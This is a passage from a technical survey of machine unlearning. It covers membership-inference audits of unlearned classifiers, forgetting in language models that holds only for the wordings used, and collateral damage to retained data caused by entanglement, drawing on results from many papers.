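A loss of 0.36 is not unusual for a cat picture, so an attacker who applies the same rule to every picture would not notice it. But it is very unusual for the ordinary cat in the table. Suppose that retrained models give that picture an average gap of about 3.9 between the two logits, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A loss of 0.36 corresponds to $p = 0.70$ and a gap of 0.85, which is about six standard deviations below that average.

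U-LiRA, the per-example attack that Hayes and colleagues introduced, looks for differences of this kind. It rescales the probability of the correct answer to $o = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and fits one normal distribution to this number in models that forgot the example (mean $\mu_1$, standard deviation $\sigma_1$) and another in models that never trained on it ($\mu_0$, $\sigma_0$). For a new model, the estimated probability that it once trained on the example is

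$$\frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the normal curve at $o$. If the two groups coincide, the answer is always one half and the attacker learns nothing.

To build and test the attack, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They made each one forget 40 different sets of 200 pictures from a single class, which gave 10,240 unlearned models, half for building the attack and half for testing it. For each of the 5,000 pictures in the class, the attack used 128 models that had forgotten the picture and 128 that had never trained on it.

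Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best attack that applies one rule to all pictures were both right more than 78% of the time. After SCRUB, or after a method that pushes many weights towards zero, the simpler attack fell below 55%, so unlearning looked nearly successful. But U-LiRA's advantage over guessing (50%) was two to three times as large. If the simpler attack scored 54%, U-LiRA would score between 58% and 62%.

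Individual pictures vary around that average, and every method Hayes and colleagues tested made some of the forgotten pictures easier to identify than before. Results for a single picture also vary by chance. The researchers repeated training and unlearning 100 times for one picture, changing only the order of the data. The attack gave this picture an average membership probability above 0.9, but it was wrong about ten of the 100 models. A person's deleted photograph might therefore be hard to identify after one run and easy to identify after another with the same settings.

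Unlearning also reduced privacy for people who had not asked for their data to be removed. After descent-ascent, nearly 70% of the retained pictures in that class were easier to identify as training data. Hayes and colleagues think this is because the method trains on those pictures again, encouraging the model to overfit them.

The classifiers in these experiments reached only 73% test accuracy because each was trained on half the data, without the usual random crops and flips. They probably memorised more than a well-trained classifier would, so the exact percentages may not apply to other classifiers. U-LiRA also detects only that outputs differ, without distinguishing overshooting from forgetting too little, and heavy damage to the classifier can hide both. Georgiev and colleagues lowered U-LiRA's accuracy almost to 50% by raising the learning rate of gradient ascent until the classifier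 had lost 20 points of validation accuracy.

### Testing the hardest examples

Hayes and colleagues chose their forget sets at random within a class. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that random selection still makes unlearning look too safe, because most pictures are ordinary ones that models hardly memorise. Their audit, RULI, mixes highly memorised pictures with well-protected ones and checks the two groups separately. On CIFAR-10, they tuned each method to match the retrained model's accuracy as closely as possible. They then measured the share of forgotten pictures an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging only 1% of never-trained pictures, where guessing would find 1%.

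| Method | Accuracy gap from the retrained model on the forget set | Well-protected pictures identified | Highly memorised pictures identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing small weights, then training on the retain set | 4 points | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 7.5 points | 0.0% | 8.5% |
| Gradient ascent, then training on the retain set | 7.75 points | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Descent-ascent | 15.5 points | 1.6% | 18.5% |

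Ascent followed by retain training has nearly the same accuracy gap as SCRUB but exposes well over twice as many memorised pictures. The table reports a single run per method, so small differences mean little.

In a comparison averaged over ten runs, the choice of pictures mattered more than the use of RULI's new attack. When the pictures SCRUB had forgotten came at random from one class, U-LiRA identified 1.1% of them, which looks like perfect privacy, and RULI's attack identified 1.7%. When the pictures were highly memorised, U-LiRA identified 8.6% and RULI's attack 11.8%.

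These leaks probably occur mostly because the models forget too little. In one set of CIFAR-10 results, the retrained model classified 59.5% of the forget set correctly, while three of the four unlearned models scored between 65% and 81%. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging gradients over a batch is responsible, because a step that suits the batch as a whole is too weak for its most memorised pictures. The cat in the costume has the same problem at step 1,005. The four methods also made the models forget memorised pictures that they should have kept. Accuracy on those pictures averaged 65%, compared with 96% for the retrained model.

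RULI also tests whether an observer can tell an unlearned model's outputs from a retrained model's. The method that removes small weights did best on privacy, where the attack was right 54% of the time, but its outputs could be distinguished from a retrained model's with 81% accuracy. These results can both hold if unlearning distorts the model's outputs on forgotten and never-seen pictures in the same way, which makes the two kinds of picture indistinguishable but leaves the model unlike a retrained one. On small language models that had to forget short memorised sequences, accuracy at telling unlearned outputs from retrained ones reached 90%.

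Audits from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) estimates a minimum for $\varepsilon$, the tolerance in the formal definition of unlearning, with $\delta$ set to zero. The estimates were very small for methods with a mathematical guarantee, but regularly reached the tens or higher for methods without one. At $\varepsilon = 10$, an outcome can be about 22,000 times as likely after unlearning as after retraining.

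However, an audit can check every example and still miss overshooting. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) counts the forgotten examples on which the unlearned model's output is closer to a retrained model's than to the original's. Gradient ascent scored well on this count even though it destroyed the model. In the toy example, the half-hidden cat starts at 0.99 and should end at 0.70. If ascent pushes it down to 0.05, the example still passes, because 0.05 is closer to 0.70 than to 0.99.

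Gulati and Wunder also set only a lower limit, requiring the loss on the forget set to rise at least half as far as it does in the retrained model. They use a membership test to catch losses that rise too far, and they require little change on retained data. The requirement on retained data was essential because, in one test of descent-ascent, four of seven learning rates passed the membership test on average but multiplied perplexity on retained text by at least 12. On the dataset where the membership test was valid, none of the settings they tried for descent-ascent, SCRUB or negative preference optimization met all the requirements, while retraining met them in all three runs.

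### When the highest error is the aim

Someone removing a bias or dangerous knowledge can argue that overshooting is fine, because they want the model to fail on the forget set. Critics of overshooting largely allow for this. Hayes and colleagues say only that a large error on the forget set is "not always an ideal outcome", and Georgiev and colleagues limit their work to removing the influence of data rather than concepts or knowledge.

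The reply is strong for wrong labels. A model retrained without a mislabelled picture would usually give the wrong label very little probability, so its loss on that label would be high, and gradient ascent could raise the loss a lot before exceeding that target. For dangerous knowledge, matching the retrained model may not be enough. A model that never read certain papers on pathogens might still work out part of their content from ordinary biology, and the developer would want to prevent that too.

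But beyond a certain point, raising the loss has no benefit. Lowering the probability of a dangerous answer from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the loss, from 4.6 to 9.2, although the model was already very unlikely to give that answer. The extra training steps can still change the model's behaviour on other inputs, as they did with the random strings that Hayes and colleagues left out of the updates.

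## Forgetting that holds only for the examples used

Narrow forgetting happens because unlearning updates lower the probability of particular word sequences, while the same fact can usually be expressed in many other ways. A model may also be able to infer the fact from related ones.

### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities that a model gives to all possible answers add up to one, so if unlearning makes one answer less likely, others must become more likely. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 to the exact sentence in the forget set, 0.08 to a rewording of it and 0.02 to a sentence that says something different. If unlearning lowers the exact sentence to 0.05 and the other two keep their proportions, the rewording rises to 0.76 and the different sentence to 0.19. The chance that the model states the fact has only dropped from 0.98 to 0.81. Gradient ascent reduces this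 chance even less because it raises the most likely alternatives fastest.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, call this the squeezing effect. One of their examples is a question about which language an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, writes in. After negative preference optimization (NPO), whose forget loss fades as forgetting proceeds, the probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model replied, "She mainly writes in English", the same fact in fewer words. This is weak evidence on its own, since a model that had never read about her might well guess English.

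Li and colleagues' larger experiment is more convincing because it includes a retrained model. They collected many answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. The most probable answers were also the closest in meaning to the ones they wanted to remove, as judged by a language model. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first made these answers more likely. Their probability later dropped under gradient ascent as the whole model deteriorated, but stayed high under NPO. The NPO model's answers were also much closer in meaning to the forgotten ones than the retrained model's were, so lucky guesses cannot explain the whole effect.

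*Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) found the same problem on TOFU. Unlearned models gave reworded answers a probability of up to 17% for questions used in unlearning, and the probability tended to be higher when the question was reworded too.

### Different questions about the same fact

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested whether forgetting carries over from one set of questions to another. They took 170 claims from 76 computer science papers in the training data of OLMo, an open language model. For each claim they wrote multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and reasoning questions, which they divided into two sets. They then used descent-ascent on the first set and measured the share of exactly correct answers:

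| Questions | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| First set, used in unlearning | 94% | 58% |
| Second set, about the same claims | 89% | 88% |
| Claims from papers that these papers cite | 91% | 84% |
| Other content of the same papers | 83% | 72% |

Performance on the second set barely changed, though it should have dropped along with performance on the first. It fell more on material the model was supposed to retain, including by 11 points on other content from the same papers. So an update can fail to remove the target fact beyond the examples used and still damage related knowledge.

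Paul and colleagues conclude that forgetting mostly stays within the set used for unlearning, but their results are more mixed. When they unlearned the second set instead, accuracy fell by about 6 points on that set and by 16 on the first. On medical claims, NPO with a retain loss reduced Llama 3's accuracy from 72% to 27% on the set used for unlearning, and from 56% to 15% on the other set of questions about the same claims. The model also lost a lot of unrelated knowledge, with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, dropping from 65% to 47%.

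A model can also infer a forgotten fact from related ones. For example, it may no longer say that Richard Perry is Reid Perry's father, but it can work this out if it still knows that Reid and Reed are full brothers and that Richard is Reed's father. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that such inferences can make unlearning much less effective, even if the model has low confidence in the related facts.

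Such an inference is not always a failure, because a retrained model could also make it if the two remaining facts are in the retain set. Someone who wants to make Reid's parentage impossible to infer would have to put some of the related facts in the forget set too.

### Few facts to forget, everything else to keep

Peleg and colleagues describe unlearning as an asymmetric generalization problem. It has to remove a short list of facts under every wording and every indirect way to reach them, while preserving the rest of the model's knowledge, which nobody can list.

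This makes the choice of retained examples unusually important. Suppose every forget question names the *Challenger* disaster and many begin "How many seconds after". The model can lower its loss by suppressing the facts, but also by failing on any question that concerns the shuttle, contains the word "Challenger", or begins that way. Only the retained examples rule out these broader failures. Peleg and colleagues therefore say that the retain set defines the effective forget set.

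The SUITE benchmark covers the *Challenger* disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship, with 25 facts on each. A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact, and a reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic. An indirect question leaves out the topic's name, for example by referring to "the disaster of January 1986". Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if no variant elicits it. Different language models wrote the training and test variants, so that a method could not succeed by learning one model's style. The indirect questions appear only in the test.

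The retained questions are just as detailed. They come in 16 tiers, ordered from most to least closely related to the topic, starting with other facts about the shuttle *Challenger*, such as the year of its first flight. Other questions copy the form of a forget question ("How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?"), reuse one of its words (as in a question about the depth of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific), or cover general knowledge. The last five tiers appear only in the test.

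To measure the effect of the training data, Peleg and colleagues unlearned the *Challenger* facts from a three-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways. The coarse training set had only direct forget questions and retained questions on related topics, like an earlier benchmark. The fine one was SUITE's own training set. Both columns of results come from the SUITE test:

| Method | Facts still revealed, coarse training | Retained questions correct, coarse training | Facts still revealed, fine training | Retained questions correct, fine training |
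|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 100% | 51.1% | 100% | 51.1% |
| Descent-ascent | 16% | 23.8% | 4% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% | 40.8% | 12% | 39.8% |
| PDU, which treats unlearning as constrained optimization | 92% | 39.5% | 36% | 46.8% |
| JensUn, which trains towards a refusal | 12% | 45.7% | 0% | 49.1% |
| RMU, which scrambles internal activations on forget examples | 100% | 46.9% | 100% | 49.8% |

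After coarse training, most of these methods would have looked successful in a test with only direct questions. The NPO model revealed just 16% of the facts on direct questions and the RMU model 4%, but they revealed 92% and 100% on reverse questions. With the finer data, the NPO model went from almost complete failure to revealing 3 facts out of 25. The descent-ascent model had already forgotten most of the facts after coarse training, and with the finer data it kept nearly twice as much of the other knowledge.

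Part of this improvement is unsurprising, because both the fine training set and the test contain reverse questions. The indirect questions are a better check of generalization. After coarse training with either NPO or descent-ascent, they revealed three facts that the direct questions had missed. After fine training, they revealed one such fact for NPO and none for descent-ascent, though this improvement is based on very few facts. For RMU, the indirect questions still revealed 15 extra facts, and no choice of training data in the experiment fixed this.

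Peleg and colleagues had also tuned the methods on the *Challenger* topic. When they unlearned all four topics one after another, some questions still revealed an average of 38% of the facts after descent-ascent, 33% after PDU, 29% after NPO and 14% after JensUn. Their improved version of JensUn left only 3%. After descent-ascent, 84% of the model's answers to forget questions were also gibberish, and its accuracy on the closest tier of retained facts fell from 44% to 17%.

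The models' mistakes show that the learned boundary between what to forget and what to keep can be crude. After coarse training, a model unlearned with NPO said that the first letter to appear twice in the word "Challenger" is C. A model unlearned with RMU reacted to every capitalized "Challenger", whatever the subject, but not to the word in lower case.

### Tests that use only the forget set

Most evaluations could not have found these problems, because they measure forgetting on the forget set itself or on very similar questions. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) compare this to judging an ordinary model without a validation set. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on twelve fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to remove one novel. The further a sentence from that novel's fan fiction was from the novel's own sentences in the model's internal representation,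 the less forgotten it was according to a standard membership score.

They then built a method for producing similar test sentences for any forget set. It first fine-tunes a copy of the original model on the forget set, which shows what else becomes more likely when a model learns from that text. It then rewords each forgotten sentence several times, favouring words that the fine-tuning made more likely and moving the sentence's internal representation away from those of the forget set. It keeps only fluent results whose representations are far enough from those of the forget set, and to which the fine-tuned copy assigns a clearly higher probability than the original model does.

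Jia and colleagues applied this to three language models, three forget sets (a novel, toxic comments and text related to biological weapons) and two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU. They scored the resulting 18 models with seven common measures, including the loss and membership inference attacks. In 61% of cases, the average score on the new sentences differed from the average on the forget set by more than half a standard deviation, and the new sentences mostly looked less forgotten than the forget set.

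This shows that a good score on the forget set may not extend to material derived from it. The 61% is weak evidence of how often this happens on ordinary text, because the method deliberately looks for sentences on which the scores are likely to disagree. In the fan fiction experiment, as Jia and colleagues describe it, the model had also trained on the fan fiction, so a model retrained without the novel would still know those stories. They say explicitly that they want to test the removal of knowledge, which can require more than deleting the influence of particular records. A publisher might want the model to forget the fan fiction too, but a person who asks a company to delete one document usually has no such interest.

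*Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Microsoft Research, 2026) found that on TOFU, too, high forget quality did not mean that the facts were gone.

### How the model first learned the fact

How well an unlearning procedure works can depend on how the original training data presented the fact. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned models on invented facts. Some models saw a single description of each fact, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father", while others saw several paraphrases, such as "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry". They then unlearned some of the facts and tested the models on wordings that had not appeared during fine-tuning or unlearning.

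The study ran each method at a range of strengths and plotted how much of the retained knowledge survived as the target knowledge disappeared. The area under this curve is 0.5 if both disappear at the same rate, and higher if the method removes the target facts faster. Learning from paraphrases before unlearning gave an equal or better result in 44 of 48 comparisons across models, datasets, methods and two versions of the score. For the small model Gemma 2, for example, gradient ascent on the original training text was barely selective after learning from one description, scoring 0.52, but scored 0.60 after learning from several.

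Facts that the model had learned better were easier to remove. Before unlearning, the Llama 2 model trained on paraphrases gave the right answer a probability of 0.68 in unfamiliar wordings, compared with 0.47 for the model trained on single descriptions. A likely explanation is that paraphrases lead the model to store one fact that serves many wordings, so an update aimed at one wording affects the others. With a single description, the model may store much of the fact as a memorized sentence, which the update can remove without affecting the rest of what the model stored. Wu and colleagues measured only the models' outputs, so this explanation is a guess about what happens inside them.

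The advantage disappeared when the training text mixed facts to forget with facts to keep. The model learned from short biographies, each covering a person's parents, job, birthplace and so on, and then had to forget a few of those details. Most scores were close to 0.5. They rose when Wu and colleagues chose all the facts about certain people instead of scattered details, or when each biography listed its facts in separate sentences. But to use these findings, a developer has to prepare the data before training, usually long before anyone asks for a deletion. All the experiments used facts learned in fine-tuning, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for facts learned in pretraining.

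### Adding paraphrases to the forget set

A developer who cannot change the original training data can still change the forget set. *ReLearn* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite each forgotten question in many ways, for example by adding a situation around it or changing what it asks for, and trains on these variants alongside retained data. The test then needs different paraphrases, because the model might forget only the variants it was trained on. For this reason, *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which introduced JensUn, used different language models to write the training and test paraphrases.

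Li and colleagues sample the model's most confident answers and add them to the forget set, so that unlearning also lowers the probability of rewordings that would otherwise become more likely. When a one-billion-parameter Llama model had to forget 10% of the fictional authors in TOFU, this method gave a utility score of 0.63, compared with 0.58 for NPO and 0.71 for the retrained model. Its forgetting score was also slightly better than NPO's. When the model had to forget only 1%, descent-ascent kept utility at 0.72 but forgot much less, and adding the model's own answers improved forgetting but lowered utility to 0.62. All of these methods included a retain loss.

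Those comparisons change more than the forget set, because the methods also use different losses. Wu and colleagues provide a cleaner test, in which gradient ascent stays the same and only the text of the forget set changes. These are their scores for facts that the model had learned from a single description or as part of a biography:

| Model and facts | Exact training text | One new wording | Several new wordings |
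|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, single descriptions | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3, single descriptions | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2, single descriptions | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Llama 2, TOFU authors, single descriptions | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2, biographies | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3, biographies | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2, biographies | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

In the first three rows, new wordings made the model lose the target facts faster relative to the retained ones, and the first new wording gave more than half of the gain. In the biography rows, new wordings made the results worse. All three scores for several wordings are below 0.5, which means the model lost the facts it was meant to keep faster than those it was meant to forget. A new sentence about Reid Perry's father probably also affects whatever the model uses to recall his birthplace, if it learned both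 from the same passage. The differences are small, and the TOFU row goes against the general pattern for single descriptions, so the safest reading is that paraphrases can increase the harm to retained data but don't always.

SUITE cannot settle this either, because its finer training set adds both forget questions and retained questions. Accuracy on retained questions rose for every method except NPO, where it fell by one point. The retained questions near the boundary may have prevented damage that the additional forget questions would have caused alone.

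*Learning What to Forget* (2026) shows that broad forgetting can severely reduce retained knowledge when forgetting and retention are not well balanced. On TOFU, with 5% of the authors to forget, JensUn reduced a one-billion-parameter Llama model's score on paraphrased questions about those authors from 90.5 to 0. The model's score on retained authors also fell, from 42.9 to 1.1, although JensUn had kept almost all of the retained knowledge in the *Challenger* experiment. The paper's own method, which learns how much weight to give each token in a forgotten answer, kept the retained score at 37.1 but left the score for forgotten authors at 37.5.

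## How the damage reaches retained data

Unlearning can harm retained data because the same weights produce the predictions for every example. When a small step of gradient ascent, of size $\eta$, raises the loss on a forgotten example $x_f$, the loss on a retained example $x_r$ changes by about

$$\eta\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x_r) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x_f)$$

If the two gradients are perpendicular, their dot product is zero and the prediction on the retained example hardly changes. If they point in similar directions, the loss on the retained example rises too. In a linear classifier, the gradient for an example is a multiple of its input, so two pictures with the same label have similar gradients if they look alike. In a deep network, the product also depends on how similarly the network represents the two examples internally. Researchers call this dependence "entanglement",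 whether it comes from the data or the network's internal features.

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that gradient ascent and descent-ascent often fail because they ignore entanglement between the forget set and the retained data. Both methods assume that a model can get worse on the forget set without getting worse on the retained data.

### Random forget sets

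A random forget set depends on the retain set simply because both come from the same collection. To the retrained model, the forgotten pictures are ordinary unseen ones, so its accuracy on them should be close to its test accuracy. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues make this precise with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value. If $A_{\text{test}}$ is the retrained model's accuracy on unseen data and $A_{\text{forget}}$ is its accuracy on a random forget set of $|F|$ examples, then for any gap $t$

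$$\Pr\big[\,|A_{\text{test}} - A_{\text{forget}}| \ge t\,\big] \le 2\exp(-2|F|t^2)$$

For 1,000 forgotten examples and a gap of 5 percentage points, the bound is $2e^{-5}$, or about 1.3%. For 500 examples it is 16%, and for 100 it is above 100%, which makes it uninformative. The real gap is often much smaller than the bound allows. For example, it was half a point when He and colleagues removed 500 CIFAR-10 pictures.

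If a classifier has 93% test accuracy but gets only 60% of 1,000 randomly chosen forgotten pictures right, it is almost certainly far from the model retrained without them.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues conclude that lowering accuracy on a random forget set inevitably harms test performance, but the bound does not prove this because it applies only to the retrained model. A large network could in principle misclassify those 1,000 pictures and still do well on others. In practice, plain ascent tends to lower forget and test accuracy together, as in the CIFAR-100 results from *Deep Unlearn*.

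### When the original model is already right

Descent-ascent can do harm even when retraining would change nothing. The simplest case in *Ascent Fails to Forget* is a model with one weight, $w$, and training examples that are all identical. The loss on each is $e^{-w}$, a stand-in for the logistic loss that is easier to analyse. A ridge penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$, with $\lambda = 0.1$, discourages large weights. The original model minimises $e^{-w} + 0.05w^2$, and the derivative is zero when

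$$0.1\,w = e^{-w}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w e^{w} = 10 \quad \text{and} \quad w \approx 1.75$$

Removing some of the examples does not change the average loss on the others, so retraining also gives 1.75. Descent-ascent instead minimises the average retain loss minus the average forget loss, plus the penalty:

$$e^{-w} - e^{-w} + 0.05w^2$$

The first two terms cancel, and the penalty pulls the weight to 0. If the weight is treated as a logit, the probability of the correct label falls from about 0.85 to 0.5, so the model no longer prefers either label. Early stopping cannot help, because the original model already equals the retrained one and every step moves away from it. Scaling the ascent term by a tenth reduces the error but does not eliminate it, and the weight ends at 1.68.

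The same analysis covers data with several unrelated kinds of example, each with a weight of its own. That weight then solves $we^w = s/\lambda$. For the original model, $s$ is this kind's share of all the training data. For the retrained model, it is this kind's share of the retain set, and for descent-ascent it is that share minus this kind's share of the forget set. Suppose that 450 of 900 retained examples are of one kind, and that the forget set has 100 examples:

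| Forgotten examples of this kind | Original weight | Retrained weight | Descent-ascent weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| 25 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 54 | 1.33 | 1.33 | falls without limit |

In the first two rows, retraining raises the weight slightly, because this kind makes up half of the retain set but less than half of the full data. Descent-ascent lowers it from the first step, which is the wrong direction. In the last row, ascent outweighs descent so much that the objective has no minimum.

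This can also happen when forgotten and retained examples overlap only partly. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues calculated numerically when descent-ascent must move away from the retrained model under partial overlap. The range of cases was usually large and grew with the fraction of data to forget. They acknowledge that all these models are very simple and that a more complex model or method might avoid the problem.

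Real pictures can come close to the identical examples. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for the forget sets that are hardest to unlearn. Their algorithm alternates between unlearning a candidate forget set and reselecting the examples on which the unlearned model still has a low loss. It picked a tenth of CIFAR-10, and a classifier retrained without those pictures still classified all of them correctly, compared with 94.7% for a random tenth. They suggest this is probably because the chosen pictures are strongly correlated with the pictures that remain. In celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour, many of the chosen pictures showed blonde women, a large group that is easy to learn.

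These averages over ten runs compare the hard set with random ones:

| Method | Retained pictures correct, random forget set | Retained pictures correct, hard forget set | Forgotten pictures correct, hard forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set only | 97.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
| SCRUB | 88.3% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Random labels | 100% | 100% | 98.1% |
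| Boundary expanding | 98.8% | 81.4% | 80.5% |
| Boundary shrinking | 94.3% | 78.3% | 70.3% |

The last two methods give the forgotten pictures new labels, and on the hard set they lost 19 and 22 points of accuracy on retained pictures. They trained the classifier out of answers that a retrained model would still give, which also reduced accuracy on similar retained pictures. Random labels barely changed accuracy, but a membership test classified 97% of the forgotten pictures as never having been in the training data, compared with 0% for the retrained model. The outputs had therefore changed a great deal, even though the top answers had not.

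Whether these sets are hard to unlearn depends on the standard. Fan and colleagues call them worst-case because their influence does not show up as lower accuracy after unlearning. Measured against the retrained model, however, there is very little to undo. On the hard set, a method that retrained only the last layers on retained data barely changed the classifier and came within 0.1 points of the retrained model, averaged over four measures. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) makes a similar point about examples that a model has not memorised, which count as already unlearned because the predictions would be the same without them.

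Near-duplicates also make some datasets poor tests of unlearning. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has many of them. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found that the original and retrained models hardly differed on the forget set, even when it was a tenth of the data. Any method can therefore seem to succeed on MNIST by taking tiny steps.

### Harm that later training does not repair

Ordinary training on the retain set can fail to repair the damage afterwards, as the same paper shows in an example with 14 data points. The points lie along a line: five negative at $-1$, four positive at 1, one negative at 3 and four positive at 4. The classifier is a sigmoid with two weights, one for the position and one for its square. The best weights classify every point correctly except the negative one at 3.

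The task is to forget two of the four positive points at 4. Retraining keeps essentially the same solution, which classifies 11 of the remaining 12 points correctly. In descent-ascent, the two forgotten points cancel the two retained points at the same position, so the objective is the same as if there were nothing at 4. The best solution for the other ten points is a different boundary, which classifies all ten correctly, including the one at 3. But it misclassifies the two retained points at 4, so the classifier now gets 10 of the 12 right.

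Ordinary training on all 12 points does not undo this, because the new boundary is a local minimum of the retain loss. Every small change increases the loss, so gradient descent stays there, although a better solution exists.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that the exact cancellation does not depend on weighting ascent and descent equally, because a similar example exists for any weighting. If each forgotten point counts double, one forgotten point at 4 produces the same cancellation as two did under equal weighting. But their argument concerns where the minima lie, not the path a particular training run takes. The example proves that permanent damage is possible, but does not show how often it happens in networks with millions of weights, which may offer many more ways out of a poor solution.

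### Which forget sets cause the most trouble

To test real networks, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues used nine CIFAR-10 forget sets from Georgiev and colleagues' work. Three were random, with 10, 100 and 500 images. The other six came from a matrix of how much each training image affects the predictions on every other one. They were based on the matrix's first two principal components, which are the two strongest common patterns of influence. For each component, one set contained the 10 images with the highest scores, another the 100 highest, and the third the 250 highest and 250 lowest.

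They ran gradient ascent with 35 combinations of settings and descent-ascent with 48 on ResNet-9, a small image network. They trained 100 models for each combination and scored them with KLoM. Most combinations either left the network close to the original or broke it, with differences between the types of forget set:

- On pictures that scored highly on the first component, no combination showed any sign of unlearning.
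- On random pictures, some runs of gradient ascent brought the outputs on the forget set closer to the retrained models', but did considerable damage elsewhere. Only the set of ten allowed apparent success without that damage, and only with a well-chosen learning rate and stopping time.
- On pictures that scored highly on the second component, some runs of descent-ascent improved the forget set without breaking the network. They cost about a quarter as much as retraining, to remove 0.2% of the data.

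Larger forget sets and more influential pictures made success less likely. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that the pictures in a leading component all push the network in the directions to which its predictions are most sensitive. Ascent on these pictures would then move the decision boundary for all inputs, while the effects of random pictures would spread over many weaker directions. However, descent-ascent did better on the second component than expected if structured sets were always worse than random ones.

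*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) measured entanglement more directly, by how much the forget and retain sets mix in the network's internal representation. It compared data splits with low, medium and high entanglement, and every unlearning method did worse when entanglement was high. Several methods came very close to retraining on the hard sets in *Challenging Forgets*, but those sets contain only pictures that the retrained model still gets right, so a method can succeed by doing almost nothing. An entangled set can also contain memorised pictures whose predictions have to change.

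Both comparisons change the forget set, which can change other things besides entanglement. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) points out that earlier studies had always kept the model fixed and varied either the data or the unlearning method. It instead applied three methods to the same data in models whose features were entangled to different degrees, and found that unlearning caused more collateral damage in models with more entangled features.

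### Damage near the forget set

If damage travels through shared features, it should be worst on data that resembles the forget set. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, tested this on CIFAR-100, whose classes form 20 broader groups of five. They trained a network to name the group and then made it forget "aquarium fish". The four sibling classes in the fish group are flatfish, rays, sharks and trout. These are accuracies on test pictures, with averages over three runs for most methods:

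| Method | Aquarium fish | Four sibling classes | 95 distant classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set only | 62.3% | 77.8% | 83.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 56.0% | 59.0% | 80.6% |
| SCRUB | 7.0% | 54.8% | 75.4% |
| SalUn, which relabels pictures and updates only selected weights | 3.0% | 34.9% | 71.8% |
| DELETE, which trains towards adjusted outputs of the original model | 0.7% | 2.8% | 82.1% |
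| Cheng and colleagues' method | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 21 points on the sibling classes and by about 5 on the distant ones, although the network still recognised more than half of the aquarium fish. After DELETE, the network could barely recognise any fish. Average accuracy over the 99 retained classes would obscure the larger loss on the sibling classes, because it falls only from 85% to 79%.

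The task makes such damage more likely than usual. All five classes share the label "fish", and the aim was the lowest possible accuracy on aquarium fish, not the accuracy of a retrained model. A network trained without aquarium fish would probably still classify many of them as fish because they resemble the others. To misclassify aquarium fish while still classifying trout correctly, the network has to learn a boundary between them that its original task didn't require.

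Cheng and colleagues draw that boundary in two stages. The first raises the loss on the forget set and uses a penalty, adjusted automatically during training, to keep the loss on the distant classes at its original value. It leaves out the siblings because their gradients conflict with those of the forget set. The second stage trains on the siblings but removes from each update any part that would change the loss on the forget set or the distant classes.

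Keeping the average forget loss constant was not enough. The network learned to recognise the aquarium fish that looked most like the siblings, while a higher loss on the others kept the average unchanged. The method therefore also keeps the whole distribution of forget losses fixed. Without this constraint, accuracy on the aquarium fish used in unlearning rose from 0% to about 19%.

The same pattern appeared on celebrity portraits, where gradient ascent and DELETE both reduced accuracy to 0% on the forgotten subgroup and on the rest of its class, while accuracy on the other classes stayed above 91%. The two-stage method kept accuracy on the rest of the class at 75%, down from 90%, but the model still classified 25% of the forgotten subgroup's test pictures correctly. The method also requires the developer to know in advance which retained examples are most at risk and to have them available.

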